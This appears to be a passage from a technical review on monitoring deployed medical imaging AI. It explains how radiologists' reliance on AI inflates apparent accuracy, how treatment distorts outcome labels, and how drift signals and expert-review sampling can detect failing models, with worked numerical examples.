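At the example hospital, the AI flags 90 of the month's 100 bleeds and misses 10. If the radiologists confirm all 90, dismiss every false alarm and overlook 2 of the 10, their reports contain 98 bleeds, and the AI's apparent sensitivity is 90/98, or 91.8%. If, after a year of good experience with the AI, they look less closely at unflagged scans and overlook 4 of the 10, its apparent sensitivity rises to 90/96, or 93.8%. The chart shows an improvement even though the AI hasn't changed and two more patients a month leave with an unreported bleed.

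With Se for the AI's true sensitivity and m for the share of its misses that the radiologists also overlook:

Apparent sensitivity = Se / [Se + (1 − Se) × (1 − m)]

If the radiologists catch everything the AI misses, m is 0 and the figure is correct. If they catch nothing, m is 1 and the AI appears to be perfect. Growing reliance can therefore hide a real decline:

| AI's true sensitivity | AI's misses | Shared misses | Apparent sensitivity |
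|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 2 | 91.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 4 | 93.8% |
| 80% | 20 | 4 | 83.3% |
| 80% | 20 | 8 | 87.0% |
| 80% | 20 | 13 | 92.0% |

In the last row, the chart shows no decline, even though 13 patients a month have an unreported bleed instead of 2. For that to happen, radiologists would have to overlook 65% of the AI's misses, which seems a lot, but overlooking only 40% would hide half the decline.

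Similarly, if the radiologists accept 10 of the 95 false alarms as bleeds, the apparent positive predictive value rises from 49% to 54%. If they instead distrust the AI and wrongly dismiss 5 of the 90 real bleeds it flagged, the apparent value falls from 49% to 46%.

### How far AI output moves readers

In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (2023), Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT. The radiologists had no AI in the first session, and in the other three they saw invented results that the researchers presented as the output of real AI products. These results were wrong for 12 films, calling four with lung cancer normal and eight healthy ones abnormal. Radiologists missed 2.7% of those cancers without AI and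 between 21% and 33% with it. On the eight healthy films, they recommended an unnecessary CT 51% of the time without AI and between 81% and 86% of the time with it.

The way the AI's result was presented made some difference to the miss rate, which was 33% when the radiologists believed that the result would stay in the patient's file and 21% when the software also drew a box around suspicious areas on the films it flagged. All these miss rates rest on four films and five readers, because the team excluded a radiologist who had seen through the cover story. Half of the 90 films showed cancer, a far higher share than in practice. The rates still give a rough idea of how large the distortion could be. If radiologists responded in the same way to the ten bleeds that the example AI misses, shared misses would rise from fewer than one to about three, and apparent sensitivity from 90.2% to 93.1%.

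An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast findings. A simulated AI gave correct suggestions for the first ten mammograms, to build trust, and wrong ones for 12 of the other 40. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% and 46% correctly. These figures overstate the harm to patients because they compare wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with unaided reading, but the concern for monitoring is that the ratings followed the AI.

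Experience protected readers from AI errors more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers judged 20 scans of the brain's arteries with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless variant as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. The most experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each group made only 30 such readings in each condition.

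AI advice had smaller effects where participants had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points after correct feedback and fell by 4.8 after incorrect feedback (9.6 among students). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports a 7% rate of correct first assessments overturned by wrong AI advice. Committing to an answer first may make people harder to sway, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

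Some evidence suggests that radiologists do not simply defer to AI. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions and were right on 76 of them. But this count leaves out the AI errors that most of them accepted. Agreement between the readers also rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with AI, so a second radiologist who has seen the same output is not a fully independent check. Of 65 radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two agreed that they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, although people can misjudge what influences them.

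The best field evidence comes from *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026), which covers 117,063 scans from before and after eight sites of an academic health system introduced a lung-clot detector. Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% by the second. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed in 2% to 3% of cases throughout. A hospital that used the radiologists' reports as reference labels would have measured a rise in positive predictive value from about 70% to 88%, although the product's core function had stayed the same.

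Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cannot tell whether the radiologists had learned that the AI was usually right or had begun to defer to it, and they say worry about liability may also have played a part. The early figure was too low if the radiologists were learning, and the later one is too high if they were deferring. They diagnosed a clot on 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% afterwards, which suggests they did not accept many false alarms, although errors that cancel out could also produce so small a change. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's flags and others almost none, so a change in the rota could shift the AI's measured performance.

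In a controlled experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 227 radiologists gave the AI too little weight. So the direction of the bias in any one department is uncertain, and a hospital would have to measure it.

### When treatment prevents the predicted event

Some clinical models predict future events, unlike an AI that detects a bleed already present on a scan, and a clinician who acts on the prediction can prevent the event. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, give the example of TREWS, a warning system for sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to infection. Its alerts led clinicians to order antibiotics sooner and more often. If the antibiotics prevent septic shock, a correct alert counts as a false alarm in a simple comparison of alerts with outcomes.

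This is called performativity, which means that a model's predictions change the data people later use to judge it. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) analyses it for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. Doctors who see a high predicted risk can book an early follow-up appointment.

Suppose that the model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would be readmitted without extra care. Doctors book follow-up for 80 of the 100, picked more or less by chance, and it prevents half of the readmissions in that group. Only 24 patients return, so the positive predictive value appears to be 24% when it should be 40%. More effective follow-up would lower the apparent value further. Among patients the model does not flag, its accuracy usually appears too high instead. Suppose that 45 of 900 such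 patients would be readmitted. If doctors book follow-up for 50 who worry them, including 15 of the 45, then 30 of the remaining 850 return. The share of correct low-risk predictions appears to be 96.5% among those 850, although it is 95% among all 900.

Let Y(0) be a patient's outcome without follow-up and Y(1) the outcome with it. The remedy is to estimate the probability that Y(0) is a readmission among patients the model flagged. Nobody can observe Y(0) in a patient who had follow-up, so the method gives extra weight to similar patients who did not. Each flagged patient had a one-in-five chance of receiving no follow-up, so each patient who received none gets a weight of 5. Of these 20 patients, 8 were readmitted, which gives a weighted total of 40 readmissions per 100 flagged patients, the correct answer.

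Weighting works only under two assumptions. The first is conditional exchangeability, which means that once the analysis accounts for the recorded information, the choice of treatment is unrelated to what would have happened anyway. If doctors withheld follow-up from the 20 patients who looked healthiest, and only 4 of those returned, the weighted estimate would be 20%. The hospital could not detect the error from its data unless someone had recorded how healthy the patients looked. The second assumption is positivity, which means that every kind of patient has some chance of each treatment. If all 100 flagged patients get follow-up, there are no patients without follow-up to weight. Feng and colleagues point out that this becomes more likely the more accurate the model is. The hospital also needs a period after launch, before monitoring begins, to learn how doctors choose treatments.

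In the 2022 paper, Feng and colleagues had proposed a way to avoid the weights. The hospital monitors only untreated patients and tracks how often the event occurs at each level of predicted risk. Either of two assumptions is enough to justify this: conditional exchangeability or time-constant selection bias. As an example of the second, suppose that untreated patients at a given predicted risk always have an event rate 15 points below that of all patients at that predicted risk. If the underlying risk rises from 40% to 50%, the observed rate rises from 25% to 35%, so the hospital measures the 10-point increase correctly even though both observed rates are too low.

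The shortcut fails when doctors change whom they treat. In a simulation where they did so just as the model deteriorated, the chance of detecting the deterioration dropped by 30%. Even without such a change, the alarm came much later when doctors trusted the model so heavily that they treated nearly everyone above 50% predicted risk, and the deterioration was concentrated among high-risk patients. This happened because the patients left to monitor had changed little.

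The team also ran the method on past records from 2,434 surgical patients, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. For this test, they assumed conditional exchangeability. The alarm came in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the shift had begun in May. Possible causes included changes in anti-nausea medication, a different mix of surgical patients during the pandemic and the effects of COVID-19 itself. The test shows that the method runs on hospital data, but not that the alarm was right.

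The 2023 paper compares several such procedures in twelve simulated situations. Ignoring treatment gave the fastest alarms in some situations and some of the slowest in others. Randomly assigning treatment removes the need for exchangeability, but it sped up detection only when the change affected outcomes under the treatment that doctors seldom chose. The most sensitive procedure checked whether predicted risks were too extreme in any group of patients. It does not require positivity, but without randomisation it still relies on exchangeability. An alarm from this procedure may also mean only that the model was poorly calibrated from the start.

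### Getting labels that the AI has not influenced

For imaging, the most direct remedy is to have the radiologist record "bleed" or "no bleed" before the software shows the AI's answer. The hospital grades the AI against this first reading, and the patient still benefits from the AI in the final report. Comparing the two readings also shows how often the AI changed the radiologist's mind. However, this adds a step to every scan and conflicts with triage. The system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied moves flagged scans to the top of the reading list, so a scan's position could reveal the AI's answer. A first reading also doesn't correct for bleeds that the radiologist would have missed without the AI. With two of those a month, apparent sensitivity stays at 91.8%.

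Silent running, as in the London breast-screening trial by Kelly and colleagues, prevents the AI from influencing clinicians. Patients get no benefit from the AI in the meantime, and the labels are no longer independent of it once the product goes live, so silent running provides a baseline for later monitoring. A hospital can repeat it for a new version, but by then the radiologists are probably seeing the old version's output, which may well miss many of the same bleeds as the new one.

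A hospital can keep collecting labels that the AI hasn't influenced by withholding the AI's output for a random fraction of cases. Feng and colleagues mention this option for situations where it is ethical. At the example hospital, withholding output for 10% of scans gives 200 scans a month with about 10 bleeds. After a year there would be about 120 bleeds, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 5 percentage points. Each month, the radiologist would read about nine scans without seeing the AI's correct flag. Releasing the AI's output as soon as the radiologist signs the report would limit the harm, but patients whose scans the AI would have moved up the queue would still wait longer. The selection has to be random, because a department that withheld output only on quiet mornings would be comparing different patients and different readers. With random selection, the difference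 in apparent sensitivity between the withheld scans and the rest is an estimate of the incorporation bias.

Pavlou and colleagues suggest using later clinical events as another check on an imperfect reference standard, but few patients provide such evidence. Only 3.8% of those in the lung-clot study had another scan within 30 days. When radiologists had originally diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The radiologists could have been wrong the first time, or treatment could have cleared the clot.

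Treatment records may reflect the AI's influence even more than reports do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainees sometimes assigned the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI.

The remaining option is blinded re-reading, in which experts see the images without the AI's answer or the original report. The lung-clot evaluation *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* accepted every case on which the AI and the report agreed, and let the reviewers who settled the disagreements see both answers. Blinding those reviewers would not have exposed clots that both the AI and the report missed, because the two agreed on those cases. At the example hospital, 1,809 scans a month have neither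 an AI flag nor a reported bleed. If radiologists overlook four of the AI's misses, about one in 450 of those scans contains a bleed, so finding them takes a lot of expert time. The exact amount depends on the size of the random audit.

### When no radiologist reads the scan

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, discuss a proposal to let AI issue the final report on films it classes as normal, while radiologists read the rest. As of April 2026, UK radiation rules prohibited this because a human operator must sign every report. An Oxipit product already had a European CE mark for such use. In the studies they cite, AI set up for autonomous reporting had sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%.

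If an AI with 99% sensitivity and 50% specificity reads 1,000 films, half of them abnormal, it reports 255 as normal, 5 of them wrongly, and sends 745 to radiologists. Only the films it flags get a human report, so its apparent sensitivity is 495/495, or 100%. If it missed 50 abnormal films instead of 5, its apparent sensitivity would be 450/450, still 100%. This is the case in which m equals 1. The positive predictive value would fall only from 66% to 64%, even though the AI missed ten times as many abnormal films.

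Nash and colleagues note that the usual discrepancy audits, which compare one reading with another, would no longer be available. They propose that radiologists report a random selection of the films that the AI called normal. Incident reports alone would probably not be enough, since staff report few problems with medical devices. The proposed workflow also lets clinicians ask for a radiologist's opinion, but they would presumably ask about patients who already worried them, so those cases could not replace a random selection.

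One suggestion is to mix some "normal" films into radiologists' ordinary work, because people who see only abnormal films may lose their sense of what normal looks like. Films the AI has cleared could serve this purpose and also be used to check for its misses, if they arrived unmarked in the same worklist so that readers did not know the AI had cleared them. The hospital would first have to decide what counts as normal, because published studies disagree on whether a film with minor or long-standing changes qualifies, and the number of misses depends on the definition.

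## Warning signals that need no ground truth

If no radiologist reads the films that an AI has cleared, the hospital has no reference labels for them. More often, labels arrive late, sometimes by years in breast screening. Labels can also cost too much to collect routinely. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, add that a change in the patient population can distort automatically extracted labels.

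Software can compute a label-free signal without waiting for ground truth. It can use the scans that go into the AI, the answers that come out, or how often other models and readers agree with those answers. None of these signals is an error rate, so each needs evidence that it changes when accuracy does.

### Comparing the inputs with a baseline

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022), in *CheXstray*, built an early system of this kind for chest X-rays. It compares the last 30 days of examinations, a window that moves forward one day at a time, with a reference period in which the AI's accuracy is known. Each examination supplies three kinds of data:

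- **Metadata** from the image header, such as the patient's age and sex, the direction of the X-ray beam, the manufacturer and the exposure.
- **Image features** from a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers from which it can roughly rebuild the image.
- **The AI's raw scores** for each finding.

For a continuous quantity such as age, the system uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 40% of the reference patients are under 60 but 55% of this month's are, the gap at that age is 0.15, and the statistic is the largest gap at any age. For categories such as sex, it uses a chi-squared statistic, which compares observed counts with expected ones. It then puts all the results on one scale and adds them up:

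Combined score = sum of [weight × (distance − usual distance) / usual spread]

The usual values come from the reference period. A quantity gets more weight if, in earlier data, its distance rose and fell with the AI's AUC. In this first version, the team flipped the sign, so a lower score means the new scans are less similar to the old ones.

Soin and colleagues tested the system on a year of deliberately altered X-rays from a Spanish hospital. When they mixed in side views, which the AI had not been trained to read, its AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the combined score fell to about −4. With only side views, the AUC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. In another test, they replaced the scans with ones the AI read poorly, and the score again tracked the AUC. This test was easier than it looks because they chose the difficult scans using the AI's own scores, which the system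 monitors, and had set the weights using scans chosen in a similar way. With equal weights, the curves for different levels of difficulty were close together.

Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested a successor, MMC+, on a real-world change. MMC+ takes its image features from an existing general-purpose model, so a hospital doesn't have to train its own. It also replaces the test statistics with distances that depend less on the number of scans, and it reports a margin of uncertainty. A higher score now means that scans resemble the reference data less. They used 90,581 chest X-ray examinations from Massachusetts General Hospital, with October to December 2019 as the reference period and the following 18 months as the test period.

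The team set the alarm threshold before looking for drift. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper limit on how often any quantity, whatever its distribution, exceeds its mean by T standard deviations:

Chance of exceeding the threshold ≤ 1 / (1 + T²)

For a chance of 1%, T is √99, or 9.95, which the team rounded to 10. This is cautious, because a threshold of only 2.3 would be enough for a normally distributed quantity.

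The score rose steeply in March 2020 and crossed 10 about 27 days after Massachusetts declared its COVID-19 emergency. Part of that delay was unavoidable, since a 30-day window at first contains mostly older scans. The score then stayed high until the data ended in mid-2021. Merkow and colleagues also counted how often the AUC for each finding remained within three standard deviations of its reference value:

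| Finding | In range, MMC+ below 10 | In range, MMC+ 10 or more | AUC after March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 71% | 5% | Worse |
| Lung opacity | 83% | 10% | Better |
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 91% | 39% | Slightly better |
| Fluid around the lung | 100% | 89% | Moved both ways |

A high score meant that performance had probably changed, for better or worse depending on the finding. Detection of enlarged hearts may have got worse because the share of films taken from front to back, which make the heart look bigger, rose from under 20% to over 40% in the metadata. A low score was less reassuring than the paper suggests, because AUC for enlarged hearts was out of range in 29% of the windows with low scores. Since the score never came back down, comparing high and low scores largely means comparing the periods before and after a single event.

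Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario. During the first COVID-19 wave, the AI's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed, but a detector that combined image features with the AI's outputs raised a delayed alarm. Averaging may partly explain why these results differ from those in Boston. In their simulations of changes to the mix of patients, results for single findings changed more than the averages did.

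In their simulations, the detector caught a 40% increase in the proportion of men when it used samples of 4,000 images, but with 500 it was not close to raising an alarm. The example hospital would need two months to collect 4,000 head CTs. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, whereas patients over 65 had to increase by 30%. The team could not explain the difference.

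### Watching the AI's answers

The simplest output signal is the positive rate, the share of scans the AI flags. At the example hospital this is 185 of 2,000, or 9.25%. An upgrade that tripled the false alarms would raise it to 18.75%, which staff would almost certainly notice. A fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would remove only ten flags a month, which would not stand out because chance alone typically moves the count by about 13.

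The full distribution of scores contains more information, because scores can shift without crossing the cut-off. A common way to measure the shift is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). Let P be the reference distribution over a set of score bands, Q the new one, and M the average of the two:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) = sum over the bands of P × log₂(P / M)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. JSD is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they don't overlap at all. Suppose that the upgrade that triples the false alarms also pushes other scores upwards:

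| Score band | P (before) | Q (after) | M | P × log₂(P/M) | Q × log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.154 | −0.133 |
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.16 | −0.059 | 0.082 |
| Above 0.50 (flagged) | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.14 | −0.057 | 0.084 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.037 | 0.033 |

The JSD is half of 0.037 plus half of 0.033, or 0.035. It is about 0.0001 for the fall in sensitivity, where ten bleeds move from the top band to the middle one. Two ordinary months of 2,000 scans would typically differ by about 0.0004 by chance, so the decline would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

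Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, use JSD to compare a model's scores in one month with its scores in the month before, a measure they call temporal stability. They ran three commercial products on 3,993 chest X-rays from one imaging clinic, looking for consolidation, the filling of lung tissue with fluid or pus. Up to May 2020, the monthly values were between 0.02 and 0.18. In June, when COVID-19 reached the clinic, they jumped to 0.44, 0.51 and 0.47. The team, which works for a vendor of monitoring software, gives no accuracy figures, so the jump may mean only that more patients had pneumonia.

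They treat values above 0.2 as a reason to investigate, although in the worked example a tripling of false alarms gives just 0.035. The result depends on the number of bands and the base of the logarithm, and some software reports the square root, so a hospital can't copy a threshold from another study. Comparing each month with the previous one may also miss a model that deteriorates a little every month, because no single step is large. A fixed reference period would show the accumulated change.

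Breast screening has the longest label delays, and the vendor Therapixel monitors its mammography AI through the scores alone. *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* (Aguilar, Pacilè and colleagues, 2023) covers 36,581 results from four US centres. The AI scores each lesion from 1 to 10. For each centre, the team compared the histogram of scores with one from pre-deployment tests, matched for AI version, mammogram type and machine manufacturer. They measured the similarity using Pearson's correlation between the heights of the ten bars.

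Over the whole period, the four correlations ranged from 0.975 to 0.998. When Aguilar and colleagues deliberately used a mismatched reference, the correlations dropped to between 0.36 and 0.83, so the method can catch a gross error such as an unsupported machine. A chi-squared test detected only two of these four mismatches. Aguilar and colleagues set their alert at 0.95 and conclude that the AI behaved as expected, but the lowest monthly correlation at one centre was 0.923, which required an investigation under their own rule.

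Correlation depends mostly on the histogram's tallest bars, so it can miss changes in the highest scores, which are presumably rare in screening but should include most of the cancers. If 1% of women scored 10 and half of them slipped to 9, the correlation would barely change. Correlation also ignores how far scores move. Aguilar and colleagues therefore add the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps scores must move to turn one histogram into the other. It gives more weight to a fall from 8 to 3, which could hide a cancer, than to a fall from 4 to 3.

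### Agreement with other models

Venugopal and colleagues also compare the three products' outputs, a measure they call predictive divergence. The first and second products drifted apart, with their JSD rising from 0.12 to 0.27 by June 2020, while the first and third moved closer, from 0.55 to 0.17. The authors suspect that the third product had been reporting too much consolidation all along, and that the pandemic made its answers look reasonable. A hospital using the first product would have seen one sign that the product was getting worse and another that it was getting better. Predictive divergence also compares only overall distributions, so two models that each flag 9% of patients can have a JSD of zero even if they flag different people.

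The Ensembled Monitoring Model compares a product's answer on each scan with those of five other neural networks. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, trained these networks, each of a different design, on 18,370 public head CTs to classify scans as "bleed" or "no bleed", as the product does. The number of networks that agree with the product serves as a measure of confidence in its answer. The method needs no access to the product's internals, which vendors rarely give. It does need labelled scans for training, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at about 10,000.

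The team tested it with a commercial, FDA-cleared bleed detector on 2,919 head CTs, of which 45% showed a bleed:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 (51%) | 138 (5%) |
| At least one disagrees | 848 (29%) | 454 (16%) |

The product was wrong in 9% of the cases where all five networks agreed with it and 35% of the others, so disagreement is a useful warning signal. But 138 of its 592 errors (23%) occurred with full agreement. The paper's counts imply that 117 of those 138 were bleeds that the product and all five networks missed. These bleeds were mostly very faint. A tired radiologist may overlook them too, and would be more likely to if the display showed full confidence.

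Fang and colleagues then set a rule for sending doubtful answers to a radiologist for closer review. A "bleed" answer was doubtful if at most two of the five networks agreed with it, and a "no bleed" answer was doubtful only if none agreed. They resampled their data to mimic three levels of prevalence and assumed that the radiologist would correct every wrong answer.

As prevalence fell from 30% to 5%, the relative improvement in accuracy for "bleed" answers rose from 4.7% to 38%, and false alarms, meaning correct answers sent for review, fell from 0.89% to 0.14%. For "no bleed" answers, the improvement shrank from 3.4% to 0.41% and false alarms rose from 1.1% to 1.4%, so the team sees a net benefit for those answers only at 30% prevalence.

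The two percentages seem to have different denominators, however. The improvement refers to answers of one kind and the false alarms to all scans. Converted into counts per 1,000 scans, they come to roughly this:

| Prevalence | "Bleed" answers: errors caught | "Bleed" answers: false alarms | "No bleed" answers: errors caught | "No bleed" answers: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 9 | 23 | 11 |
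| 15% | 10 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| 5% | 11 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

At 5% prevalence, a radiologist would re-read about 18 "no bleed" scans to find four missed bleeds. Many hospitals would accept that, even though the percentages look unfavourable. The product's sensitivity on this collection was only about 60%, and a more sensitive product would leave fewer missed bleeds to find.

All of this concerns confidence in a single answer, which helps the radiologist reading that scan but does not detect change over time. To do that, a hospital would have to track agreement, for example the monthly share of scans with full agreement, and investigate any change. Fang and colleagues propose this but did not test it. A drop could mean that the product or the five networks had deteriorated, or that the month's scans were harder. If a scanner upgrade misled the product and all five networks in the same way, agreement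 would not change.

### Three signals at two NHS trusts

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a single system that monitors inputs, outputs and agreement with human readers. FAMOS is federated, so each hospital processes its own images and shares only summary figures. The team installed it at two NHS trusts and ran old chest X-rays (898 at the first, 564 at the second) through two commercial AI products. Results appeared on the dashboard about 20 seconds after an image arrived. Several authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

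The input monitor flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays at the first trust as unusual. The paper attributes 90% of these to real quality problems, mainly poor positioning, although its breakdown covers only 66 of the 78 (85%). The number flagged means little because the team set the limit close to the 90th percentile of the same films' values, so nearly one in ten would have been flagged however good the images were. A limit set this way can pick out films worth checking, but it cannot be used to judge whether image quality was better or worse in a given month.

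For the outputs, the team used a statistical model to predict from age and sex how often each finding should be positive. They charted a running total of the departures from that prediction, which raised an alarm if it crossed a set limit. Three findings from one product and one from the other crossed their limits. Each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm and the team ran many of them, so some of the four alarms probably occurred by chance. The system kept raw data for only 30 days, and the second trust's input and output data expired before the researchers tried to extract them.

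Both trusts recorded how often readers agreed with the AI. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. They could see the AI's findings and accepted or rejected its answer as a whole. At the first trust, experienced radiographers accepted about 72% at the start, and the rate showed no trend. At the second, where senior trainee radiologists did the sessions around their clinical duties, the fitted acceptance rate rose from about 71% to 83%. No individual reader crossed a control limit, though one trainee's agreement declined.

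The rise could reflect learning or deference, as with the lung-clot detector that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, and Luis and colleagues had no reference labels to tell which. They also did not plant a fault for the system to find, so the study shows that hospitals can run such a system without pooling data, but does not show that it would catch a failing AI.

### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

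Suppose the example hospital replaces one of its two scanners with a model from another manufacturer. Half the scans now have a new manufacturer's name in the header, so the distribution over manufacturers changes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), a JSD of 0.31. If the AI performs as well on the new scanner, it still finds 90 of 100 bleeds and raises 95 false alarms. This harmless change has a JSD nine times as large as the 0.035 from the upgrade that tripled the false alarms.

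Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested monitors on a change that was guaranteed to be harmless. A typical image classifier condenses each image into a long list of internal features, and a final layer turns these into answers. The team altered the features of two public chest X-ray models only in ways that the final layer ignores, so every answer stayed the same. A monitor that tracked the features raised an alarm in all six tests, while one that tracked the outputs raised none.

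Each monitor missed changes that the other detected, though. Across 30 image changes, such as blur and altered contrast, the feature monitor raised alarms in 97% of tests and the output monitor in 52%. Output signals were best at predicting the loss of accuracy in the models' probabilities, but a feature signal was best at predicting the fall in AUC. In an experiment with two other networks, Badea and colleagues shifted the outputs directly. The two larger shifts made the probabilities less accurate and set off the output monitor every time, while the feature monitor raised no alarms. The changes were artificial, and the two main models had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 that the team had required in advance. The other two networks met that requirement and gave the same result for the harmless change.

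The opposite failure occurs if the head CT department redefines a bleed to include old, resolving blood collections. Suppose that twenty of the month's patients have one. The AI learned to ignore them and flags only two of the twenty, which used to count as false alarms:

| | Old definition | New definition |
|---|---|---|
| Scans the AI flags | 185 | 185 |
| Patients with a bleed | 100 | 120 |
| Bleeds the AI flags | 90 | 92 |
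| Bleeds the AI misses | 10 | 28 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 77% |

None of the label-free signals changes, and refining them would not help. Soin and colleagues explicitly assume that the relation between image and disease stays fixed. Only someone who applies the new definition to the scans can find the 18 additional misses.

### Directing expert review

An alarm from a label-free signal can help a hospital decide where to look, though it can't show whether the AI has become less accurate. If the metadata shift, experts can first read a sample from the affected group of scans, such as those from the new scanner. If the positive rate rises, they can start with the flagged scans, where any new false alarms would be. Disagreement with other models identifies individual cases to check. In Boston, a reviewer who knew that front-to-back films had doubled would have had good reason to start with the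 AI's answers on heart size.

Kore and colleagues suggest that where labels are expensive, a hospital could pay for a full evaluation only when the drift detector raises an alarm. That would save money, but the detector would never raise an alarm under the new definition of a bleed. The hospital therefore needs some expert review that happens whether or not there is an alarm.

Expert review also has to come before any change to the baseline. After a lasting change such as the pandemic, keeping the old reference period leaves the alarm on permanently. When Merkow and colleagues made the last three months of 2020 the new reference, the MMC+ score returned to its normal range, even though the AI's detection of enlarged hearts was still worse than in 2019.

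## Choosing cases for expert review and estimating performance from them

Experts cannot re-read every scan, so a hospital has to choose which ones they see, and that choice determines what it can calculate from their answers. Take the month in which the example hospital's radiologists overlook four of the ten bleeds that the AI misses. Suppose that they confirm all 90 bleeds it finds, dismiss all its false alarms, and that the label extractor makes no errors. The 2,000 scans then fall into four groups:

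| AI and report | Scans | AI errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "bleed" | 90 | 0 |
| AI flags the scan, report says "no bleed" | 95 | 95 false alarms |
| AI does not flag it, report says "bleed" | 6 | 6 misses |
| Both say "no bleed" | 1,809 | 4 shared misses |

The hospital has four main ways to choose cases for review:

| Cases reviewed | What the hospital can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
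|---|---|---|
| All discordant cases (101 a month) | How often the AI or the radiologist was right when they disagreed | Sensitivity, because shared misses stay hidden |
| Random audit | Every measure, for the AI and the radiologists | The rate of rare errors, unless the audit is very large |
| Sample weighted towards uncertain or high-risk cases | Every measure, often from fewer reviews | Errors in any group that had no chance of selection |
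| Errors that clinicians report | The kinds of error that occur | Any error rate |

### Reviewing every disagreement

Cases where the AI and the radiologist disagree contain most of the errors, and prompt review can still help the patient. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a programme that looked for bleeds, neck fractures and lung clots that the AI had flagged but the report had not mentioned, in scans where the radiologist had never opened the AI's result. Of 111,674 CT scans, 46 met these conditions, and 26 of those contained a missed diagnosis. A similar programme for lung nodules, described in *Clinical Implementation of a Combined Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing* (2023), sent 50 of 19,246 emergency CTs for a second look. Radiologists amended 34 of the reports, after a median of 11 hours. Both programmes were designed to catch what radiologists missed and excluded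 scans on which only the radiologist found something, so they could not measure how much the AI missed.

Reviewing disagreements in both directions can take far more work. In LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of chest X-ray AI reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, experts reviewed 94% of all disagreements, which meant 26,505 reviews, or 28.4% of the trial's X-rays. The AI reported on many different findings and could disagree with the radiologist on each one.

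The number of disagreements also depends on how much radiologists rely on the AI. In the lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists came to reject far fewer of the AI's flags, so a team reviewing all the disputed flags would have seen its workload per flag fall by more than half.

In its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, the FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity or specificity from it. In the guidance's example, 220 people take both a new test and an older, imperfect one. The tests disagree on nine people, and a definitive test agrees with the new one on eight of them. If investigators correct those nine results and assume that all the others are right, the new test appears to have found 45 of 46 patients with the disease, a sensitivity of 98%. But the example also includes definitive results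 for everyone else, which show that both tests missed the same six patients and wrongly called the same healthy person positive. The new test's true sensitivity is therefore 44 out of 51, or 86%.

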